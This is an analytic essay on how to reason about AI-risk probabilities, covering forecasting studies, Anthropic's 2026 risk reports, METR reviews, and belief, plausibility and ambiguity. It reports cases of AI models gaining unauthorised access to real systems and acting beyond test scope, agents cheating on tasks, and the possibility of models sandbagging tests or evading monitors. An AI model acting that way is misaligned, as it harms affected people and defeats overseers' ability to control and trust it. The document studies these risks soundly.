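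Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes. Nobody can run the full test on P(doom) yet because the question hasn't resolved, but in the researchers' version for unresolved questions, the expected movement up to any date should equal the expected fall in p(1 − p) by that date. A group of forecasters who keep changing their minds about AI but stay as unsure as before should suspect that they are reacting to noise.

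### Where a credence should end up

As evidence accumulates, a credence about a fixed fact should approach 0 or 1, while an estimate of a chance should approach the true chance, which can lie anywhere in between.

The company's uncertainty about its training runs comes from both ignorance and chance. If it could make and examine thousands of runs, it would become nearly certain whether alignment is hard. Its probability that the next run produces a hidden aim would settle at 1% if alignment is easy, or 40% if it is hard.

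Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives the share of the uncertainty that research could remove. For the next run, p is 20.5%, so the total expected movement, p(1 − p), is 0.163. Learning whether alignment is easy or hard would move the probability to 1% or 40%, a change of 19.5 points either way. Research on the method could therefore account for 0.195², or 0.038, of the expected movement, which is a little under a quarter. The other 0.125 could come only from making the run and examining the model.

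If a well-funded research field still gives loss of control a probability of 10% after many years, either researchers have learned everything except what depends on chance, as with a fair die, or their experiments have had likelihood ratios close to 1. The published estimates look much more like the second case, because forecasters of AI risk disagree, whereas people who had measured the same chance would agree on it.

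### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would bring AI sceptics and people concerned about AI closer to agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from the institute's earlier tournament, and all had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

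Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. This is a much narrower outcome than loss of control.

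| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had received from governments and the public since GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had said. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

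The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change their estimates. Of about 250 ideas, the one that best narrowed the gap between sceptical and concerned participants was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between typical members of the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

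The expected-credence rule helps to explain why the figure is so low. Suppose two people give a crux the same probability, and one will remain more worried than the other however it turns out. Each person's expected future credence equals their present one, so the expected gap between them is the same as today's. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely each outcome is. The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about much of the near future. They also gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88% respectively, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. The institute found that progress in many AI abilities was a poor crux. The rapid progress since 2023 may therefore have done little to settle their argument, though it should have corrected anyone who had expected slow progress.

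They disagreed more about what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included mass death and great misery. They disagreed partly because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many species died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

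The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical this is. It also tested how people responded to evidence, which may differ from how they should have responded.

### Can evidence about AI force agreement?

The February 2026 LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that even perfect reasoners might not converge. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value, given the evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for an asteroid larger than any people have seen strike, because everyone accepts the same mechanics and each new observation bears directly on the answer. The post argues that P(doom) isn't canonical and that collecting more data can't by itself make it so.

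It compares a framework to a programming language. Some theories are short in one language and long in another, and an ideal reasoner gives shorter theories a higher prior. A theory that ends in disaster may be simple in a language built around misaligned AI, while a theory that ends well may be simple in one built around institutions that adapt. The effort of translating between the languages limits how far apart two reasoners who use them can be, but the limit may still allow a large gap. For example, if theories of the first kind imply a 90% chance of doom and those of the second imply 1%, a reasoner who favours the first kind by 32 to 1 has an overall probability of 87%, and one who favours the second kind by 32 to 1 has an overall probability of 4%.

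Evidence would normally bring the reasoners closer to agreement, but according to the post it does not here, because both kinds of theory predict the same history up to the moment of disaster. The likelihood ratio therefore stays close to 1 and each reasoner keeps their prior. The post claims this would hold even after a thousand years of safe AI.

Some events might even move the reasoners' estimates further apart. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. The reasoner who worries about misalignment concludes that AI abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and raises their estimate of the risk. The other expects the discovery to push governments to act before anything worse happens, and lowers theirs. If they began at 80% and 20%, and the event doubles the first reasoner's odds of doom and halves the second's, they end at 89% and 11%. If most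 news has this effect, they may never agree.

A reader replied in the comments that strong evidence is common. Inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit could still use physics and geology to work out what a moon-sized rock would do to it. Facts about algorithms, economics and politics bear on AI in the same way, and people who argue about doom do cite and dispute such facts. A reasoner with unlimited patience could in principle simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count the results. The post's author answered that everyone agrees on how a rock falls, but the mechanism is disputed for AI. Unlimited computing power doesn't supply the missing data about which mechanism is real.

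The author is right that even a large amount of evidence is useless if it doesn't discriminate between theories. The simulation is also no help to anyone who can't run it. But the claim that the likelihood ratio is close to 1 is an assumption, and it is false for many theories that people hold. If advanced AI had a 1% chance of causing disaster each year, for example, the probability of a thousand safe years would be about 1 in 23,000. Such a record would be evidence against any theory of the danger except one in which it never shows in advance, such as concealed misalignment. Even that theory could be tested if we had a tool that could read a model's aims from its weights.

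Research results also help distinguish between theories, though less sharply. Google's finding that a penalty on reasoning led to more silent hacking was more probable if training tends to teach concealment than if it tends to teach honesty. Someone can always adjust a theory afterwards to fit a result, but each adjustment makes the theory longer, and by the post's standard a longer theory deserves a lower prior.

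The example of the security flaws combines two questions, whether people can control the model and whether governments will respond. Both reasoners can agree that the discovery shows greater ability. The optimist must then predict that governments will act, and a few years without new rules should count against that view. The two reasoners' opposite readings of the discovery thus lead them to different predictions about what happens next, and they need those differences to learn from it.

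The post proposes that rivals agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI acquiring $100 million of computing resources illegally and on its own. The METR question came close to meeting this condition. The sceptics said a positive finding would worry them more, and the concerned group said a negative one by 2030 would worry them less. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only a twentieth of the gap between the groups, so agreeing on the direction is not enough. The rivals also need to expect different results, and the result has to be far more probable on one view than on the other.

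## What company risk ratings express

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has far more evidence about them than outside forecasters do. Since October 2025 it has published ratings such as "very low" for the risk that misalignment in its models will lead to catastrophe. Readers can treat these ratings as rough probabilities, but they first need to know what event each rating covers and how much of the probability comes from ignorance of fixed facts.

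### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use in summer 2025 and rated the risk that their misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In April it rated a stronger model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The August rating covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly stronger model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

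Each of these ratings covers the risk that one company's models, as of a particular date, will contribute to some later catastrophe, for example through an agent that secretly sabotages safety research. None of them is a probability of losing control of AI, so someone could accept every rating and still have a P(doom) of 50% if they expect the danger to come from models that nobody has built yet.

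Anthropic also changed its definition of the event between reports. In February it counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work among the possible causes, but the August definition excludes honest mistakes. The increase for comparable events may therefore be larger than the change in the rating's wording suggests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. One reader might take "low" to mean 0.01% and another 1%. The $10 billion precaution considered earlier is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.02%, so only the second reader should advise paying for it.

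### The five parts of the estimate

In August Anthropic rated an expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If we count every catastrophe as equally bad, and the risk is small, this works much like a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides it into five parts:

total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + uncovered pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

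Each of the first three parts is a product:

P(this misalignment is present) × expected harm if it is × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it affects a broad enough range of inputs that training and testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough that they could miss it. Anthropic considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. These include a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, copying its own weights to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a major government.

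The table gives Anthropic's judgement of each factor and the kind of uncertainty that matters most for it.

| Part | Factor | Anthropic's judgement | Mainly fixed or variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Presence | Already observed | Fixed, and no longer in doubt |
| Known | Harm | Low | Variable: what a model does in each run, and with what access |
| Known | Share not prevented | Low | Variable: whether anyone catches an attempt |
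| Unknown pervasive | Presence | Very unlikely | Fixed: what the weights contain |
| Unknown pervasive | Harm | No separate claim | Fixed: the model's aims and abilities |
| Unknown pervasive | Share not prevented | Somewhat low | Fixed: whether the model can evade monitoring |
| Unknown context-dependent | Presence and harm together | Low | Both: the weights determine the trigger, and users determine whether the model meets it |
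| Unknown context-dependent | Share not prevented | Low | Variable: whether anyone catches an attempt |
| Uncovered pathways | Whole part | Low | Fixed: routes to disaster missing from the list |
| Deliberately engineered | Whole part | Low | Variable: what insiders and attackers choose to do |

Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each support only "somewhat unlikely". The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), used similar evidence.

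No single argument is enough to establish "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% credence in such misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument alone would divide the odds by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the odds to 1 to 324, or 0.3%. If all four rely on one assumption and so amount to a single argument, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or 7.7%.

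Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient for the pathways it did not cover. thezvi doubts this because the company chose the eight pathways it prepared answers to, so its success with them is poor evidence of how it would handle a ninth. Fauriat's objection to incomplete lists also applies here.

Anthropic calls the last of the five parts, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi notes, the total risk must be at least "low", however small the other four are. A rating of "very low" would make sense only if it left out engineered misalignment or used a different scale.

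### If models could hide their misbehaviour

Anthropic's first claim in the August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight people use to assess and restrain a model. Most of the judgements in the table depend on this claim, although it isn't part of the sum.

Anthropic has found no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its tests of the current ones. This is evidence against such misalignment only if Anthropic would have noticed it. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and its judgement there depends on the same assumption. So does the view that the misbehaviour already seen comes from models trying too hard to finish a task, since a model with covert capabilities could have a worse motive that nobody has noticed.

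The claim that people would prevent most of the harm depends on it too. For harm that people can reverse, Anthropic argues in four steps. A model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to make many attempts, some of them would happen where monitors are looking, someone would notice at least one, and the company would then step in. Suppose each of 30 attempts has an independent 10% chance of detection. The probability that someone notices at least one is

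1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

But if there is a 10% probability that the model can evade the monitors altogether, the figure falls to 86% and cannot exceed 90%, however many attempts the model makes. For irreversible harm, such as a successful escape, noticing the second attempt may be too late. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and limit such attempts, but thezvi finds this argument unconvincing.

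Anthropic rates the factors in words, so the numbers in the next table are invented to show how the sum behaves. The factors in each product follow the order of the formula above, and "harm" is the probability that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented it. The table leaves out the last two parts.

| Part | If models cannot hide misbehaviour | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01% | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05% |
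| Unknown pervasive | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005% | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005% | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1% |
| Total | 0.02% | 0.6% |

If models can hide misbehaviour, the total is thirty times as large, because several factors rise together. Unknown pervasive misalignment goes from a quarter of the total to three-quarters. A reader who is 90% confident that models can't hide misbehaviour should put the risk at

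0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.6% ≈ 0.08%

More than three-quarters of this comes from the 10% credence that they can. Ord and colleagues found the same effect when they allowed for a flaw in a safety argument.

According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did, and lists stronger covert capabilities than expected among the report's limitations. The evidence for the first claim comes from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing down their steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

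The objection is weaker if such abilities grow gradually. A model would then go through a stage of being only somewhat good at hiding, when testers could catch it before it learned to conceal the ability itself. Another limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, in which case testers might never see that stage.

### Greater hazard or less certainty?

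Anthropic's move to a "low" rating mostly reflects the limits of its knowledge. According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

More uncertainty can raise the probability someone gives to a risk close to zero, because the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. It doesn't always raise a probability, since a bettor who learns that a coin may be biased, but has no idea which way, should still give heads one half. But if someone who was sure that a risk is 0.02% comes to find 0.002%, 0.02% and 0.2% equally likely, their probability rises to 0.074%, the average of the three, even though they think the first estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In the invented example, lowering from 95% to 85% the credence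 that models can't hide misbehaviour would more than double the total, from 0.05% to 0.11%, without any change in the models.

Several incidents involving Claude models gave Anthropic some reason to trust its own knowledge less. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts in which staff found a fourth incident in August. That incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whose risk Anthropic rated as very low in February.

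The January incident had already happened when Anthropic gave that rating, but the company didn't know about it. thezvi therefore questions the step in the mitigation argument where someone notices at least one attempt, since Anthropic went looking for the first three incidents only after the events at OpenAI. The company has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the behaviour and the review.

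Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents on earlier models. If that explanation is right, much of the hazard existed before the incidents, which showed what it could lead to.

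The hazard has probably risen as well. Mythos 5 and Model 2 are more capable than Opus 4.6, and in April Anthropic had already rated Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors.

A test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much outcomes can vary between runs of the same model. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access for a hacking challenge and ran it 43 times. In nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The rate was 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. To show that the hazard had risen, researchers would need the rate for an older model on the same challenge. The model was also running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary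 use.

Another of Anthropic's ratings is a clearer case of ignorance. While preparing the August report, the company found that, as The Next Web reported, it had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

The filters were missing on platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models' answers. Anthropic then changed its February rating of biological risk from "very low" to "low". The new rating reflects only a change in Anthropic's knowledge, because by August what the models and contractors had done before February was already in the past. The company also concluded that other similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

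The same exercise could separate the two explanations for the rise in the misalignment rating. Anthropic could rate the February models again using everything it knew in August. A rating of "low" would mean the rise came from what Anthropic had learned, while a rating of "very low" would mean the newer models were more dangerous. The evidence so far suggests some of each, but the reason Anthropic gave is that it had become less certain. The information it gained between February and August made it less sure, just as three heads in a row did for the bettor who began 90% sure that the coin was fair.

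### METR's agreement and its doubts

METR, the testing organisation whose possible findings were the best crux between the sceptics and the concerned group, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports. Each time, it has agreed with the ratings but doubted parts of the argument for them.

In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but thought "instinctual" misaligned reasoning might go undetected. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and again accepted the low rating. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's main disagreements were that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have escaped notice.

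The criticism was sharper in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said METR's best guess was that the August rating was correct. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

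A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and doubt the method behind it. Suppose the reviewer is already 90% confident that the risk is low. Suppose also that Anthropic's method would certainly produce a rating of "low" if the risk were low, and would produce it 80% of the time if the risk were higher. A published rating of "low" would then raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 92%, and nearly all of that confidence would come from whatever the reviewer relied on beforehand.

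For Jurkovic and colleagues, that was mainly the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe even if it has hidden aims, so nobody has to determine whether it does. But companies are trying to make models more capable, and each more capable model would need a new argument that it is safe. Evidence that a training method reliably produces good aims might stay valid for longer.

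METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR had more evidence for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned a different danger, that AI will speed up research faster than people can handle. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is automation doubling the pace of AI progress. In May, METR (2026) had likewise accepted the conclusion of the February report's section on automated research but found its evidence inadequate. Such a threshold is easier to argue about than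 a rating, because the two organisations disagree about the size of something that has already happened.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took another approach. It was a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. The report judged separately whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for one, and gave no single probability.

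According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. On means, agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. On motive, 16% of their successes on hard tasks involved cheating, though METR saw no long-term goals of seeking power (URIBurner, 2026). On opportunity, monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

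The three elements involve different kinds of uncertainty. An agent's abilities are fixed once training ends, and testers can measure them unless the agent underperforms on purpose. Its motives are also fixed but much harder to observe, and cheating on tasks is only indirect evidence of a wish to escape. Opportunity depends on how companies use and supervise their agents, which managers can change in a week. Readers of the three judgements can therefore tell which one new evidence affects. If a company improved its monitoring, for instance, the judgement about opportunity should change, but not the one about motive.

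Readers can't multiply the three findings to get a probability, because the 72% is a test score, the 16% is a share of successful tasks and the 80% is a detection rate in scenarios that researchers designed. The elements also depend on one another, since an agent with greater abilities can create opportunities for itself. And "plausibly" is as vague as "low". One reader may take it to mean 10% and another 50%.

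METR's study also excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, it would not cover an agent that never ran without permission but gradually steered its developer's decisions, even if people eventually lost control as a result.

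## Whether ignorance should be reported and acted on differently

METR's readers had to guess what probability "plausibly" meant. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, defines plausibility mathematically and proposes that experts on AI risk use it. Policymakers would still ask an expert for the probability of a catastrophe, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

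### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is a star? | 1/6 | One face definitely has a star |
| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three seen faces has a star |
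| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two faces definitely don't have one |

Lohn calls the first answer belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a proposition. The third is plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that the proposition is false. The gap between them, 3/6, is due to ignorance. If the person had seen all six faces, all three answers would be the same.

Belief differs from probability because evidence for a claim can be weak without being evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the accusation justifies an 80% belief in the suspect's guilt. It doesn't justify a 20% belief in their innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

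Lohn writes an expert's state of mind as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, [C, N, I], which add up to 1. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other numbers follow from it:

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

The same probability can come from very different triplets. In the adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI, the concerned group began with a median of 25%. That could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who thinks they know everything relevant except how chance will turn out, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone with almost no evidence either way. The two groups could even have the same belief in catastrophe, despite the sceptics' probability of 0.1%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the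 evidence against catastrophe. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but expects that the groups' beliefs did differ, given the arguments each found convincing.

A high plausibility is easy to misread as a warning, because any claim that nobody has studied has a high plausibility too. For the expert with almost no evidence, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, and the plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%.

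The formula for probability also leaves out the unseen faces, which amounts to assuming that they have stars as often as the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen face equally likely to have a star or be blank would put the probability of a star at 5/12, or 42%. If an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, as in [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives a probability of 100%.

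### Combining two experts

Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. To combine their estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, confidence that there will be no catastrophe, or a mixture of the two. Lohn gets a mixture by treating the remainder as confidence that there will be no catastrophe and then trusting each expert only 30%, which assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

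| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mixture | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mixture | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the first row the experts don't contradict each other, and the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the next two rows they conflict with weight 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.68. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042.

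That 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. When there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%, so it treats both experts as having found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started from 10% instead, their 15% and 20% would each reflect evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them into 28%. Using Dempster's rule here therefore means assuming a 50% prior without stating it.

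Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts sharply disagree. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

Lohn concedes that having several rules with varied and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. The rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a belief of 0.052 for the mixture. Lohn accepts that experts would find it as hard to state belief and plausibility accurately as to state a probability, and that they have had less practice with belief and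 plausibility. The main aim is clearer communication, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the method, agrees that its language suits the way people summarise evidence.

### Distributions and intervals

A Bayesian can object that a distribution over chances already contains all this information. The chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen faces have one. Someone who gives each unseen face an independent one-in-three probability of having a star should have credences of 30%, 44%, 22% and 4% in those chances. Lohn's belief is the lowest of these chances, 1/6, and his plausibility is the highest, 4/6. The average chance, weighted by the credences, is 1/3.

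As with the coin of unknown bias, the distribution also determines how much to update after a roll, which the triplet alone does not. If the die lands on a star, the probability of a star on the next roll rises from 33% to 39%.

Lohn replies that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify, such as a bell curve. The die example supports this, since seeing three faces doesn't prove that the others follow the same pattern. But combining triplets takes assumptions too, and a distribution at least makes them visible, so readers can dispute them. A distribution can also show differences between forecasters that a triplet might not. Ben and Chloe, who both gave 1% for loss of control, could give the same triplet even though Ben doubted that alignment was hard and Chloe doubted that hard alignment would lead to disaster.

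An expert who can't choose one distribution could give an interval of probabilities. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest that an evaluator might say a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance. This would mean that inaccurate information is at least as probable as two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as probable as heads in one toss. Wilson and colleagues also want assessors to say whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. They report some consensus among risk researchers that readers find this more informative and trustworthy than other ways of expressing doubt.

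Someone with that interval would pay up to $25 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, would sell the ticket for $50 or more, and would refuse to trade at prices in between. Evidence can move both ends of an interval. If an expert's interval for a hidden aim is 1% to 20%, and the model passes a test that a model with a hidden aim is only a fifth as likely to pass as a model without one, the interval becomes 0.2% to 4.8%. But if an expert expresses complete ignorance as an interval from 0% to 100%, no test can narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0% or 100%.

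Intervals also don't always settle what to do. Suppose a government puts the probability of a catastrophe between 0.2% and 4.8%. The earlier $10 billion precaution was worth buying above 0.02%, so it is worth buying at any probability in the interval. The $1 trillion version was worth buying only above 2%, so the answer depends on where in the interval the probability lies. A bettor can decline to trade, but a government that does nothing has rejected the precaution. It needs a further rule, such as acting on the upper end of the interval, and that rule affects the decision as much as choosing a single probability would.

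### Ellsberg's urn

In expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, the best option is the one whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. For a single choice, a 10% credence and a known 10% chance count the same under the theory, but many people treat them differently.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn at random, and a correct bet on its colour wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

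No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Someone who prefers red to black should think that the probability of black is below 1/3. Someone who prefers "black or yellow", which has a probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow" should think that the probability of yellow is below 1/3. But the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3. In both cases people choose the bet whose odds they know, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

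The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a model of this preference in 2005, known as the smooth ambiguity model. It uses the same states and credences as the total-probability formula:

value = Σ credence(state) × φ(expected utility in that state)

Here the function φ describes the person's attitude to unknown odds. If its graph is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as expected-utility theory. If the graph flattens as it rises, bad states get more weight than their credence alone would give them.

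Suppose three AI systems each have an overall probability of disaster of 10%. A good outcome has a utility of 1, a disaster has a utility of 0, and φ is the square root function.

| What the 10% consists of | Value | Known chance of disaster that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| A known 10% chance | √0.9 = 0.949 | 10% |
| A chance equally likely to be 0% or 20% | (1 + √0.8) / 2 = 0.947 | 10.3% |
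| A 10% credence that disaster is certain, otherwise no danger | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 19% |

This person would treat a 10% credence that disaster is certain almost like a known 20% chance of disaster. The aversion matters much less when the possible chances are close together.

One argument that this adjustment is rational is that people may have chosen their credences badly and should protect themselves against the error. Another is that whoever filled the urn may have wanted them to lose, but people who suspect this should change their probabilities, which expected-utility theory already allows.

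The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that a bettor can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. The probability of winning is then exactly 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. A bettor therefore doesn't need to pay extra for red to get a known probability of winning.

Ambiguity aversion can also make people avoid information. Suppose a bettor has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and someone draws a ball and offers to say whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the bettor is left with a bet on black when they could have had one on red. Someone who still prefers red would pay to swap, undoing their original choice. If they foresee this, they might pay not to be told. Defenders reply that the bettor should stick to the original plan, but the bettor would then be choosing black over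 red because the ball might have been yellow, even though they now know it isn't.

Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't give a government enough reason to be cautious about AI. Delay has unknown odds too, since a less careful developer might build the same system first. The model penalises whichever option has the worst results in its bad states, which could be delay rather than launch.

### What a test is worth

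Expected-utility theory treats ignorance and chance differently when someone can learn more before choosing. Suppose a company's system has a 5% probability of causing disaster if launched. A safety test catches 80% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one.

If the 5% is a credence that the system is dangerous, the probability of a pass is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96, and the risk after a pass is

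0.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1.04%

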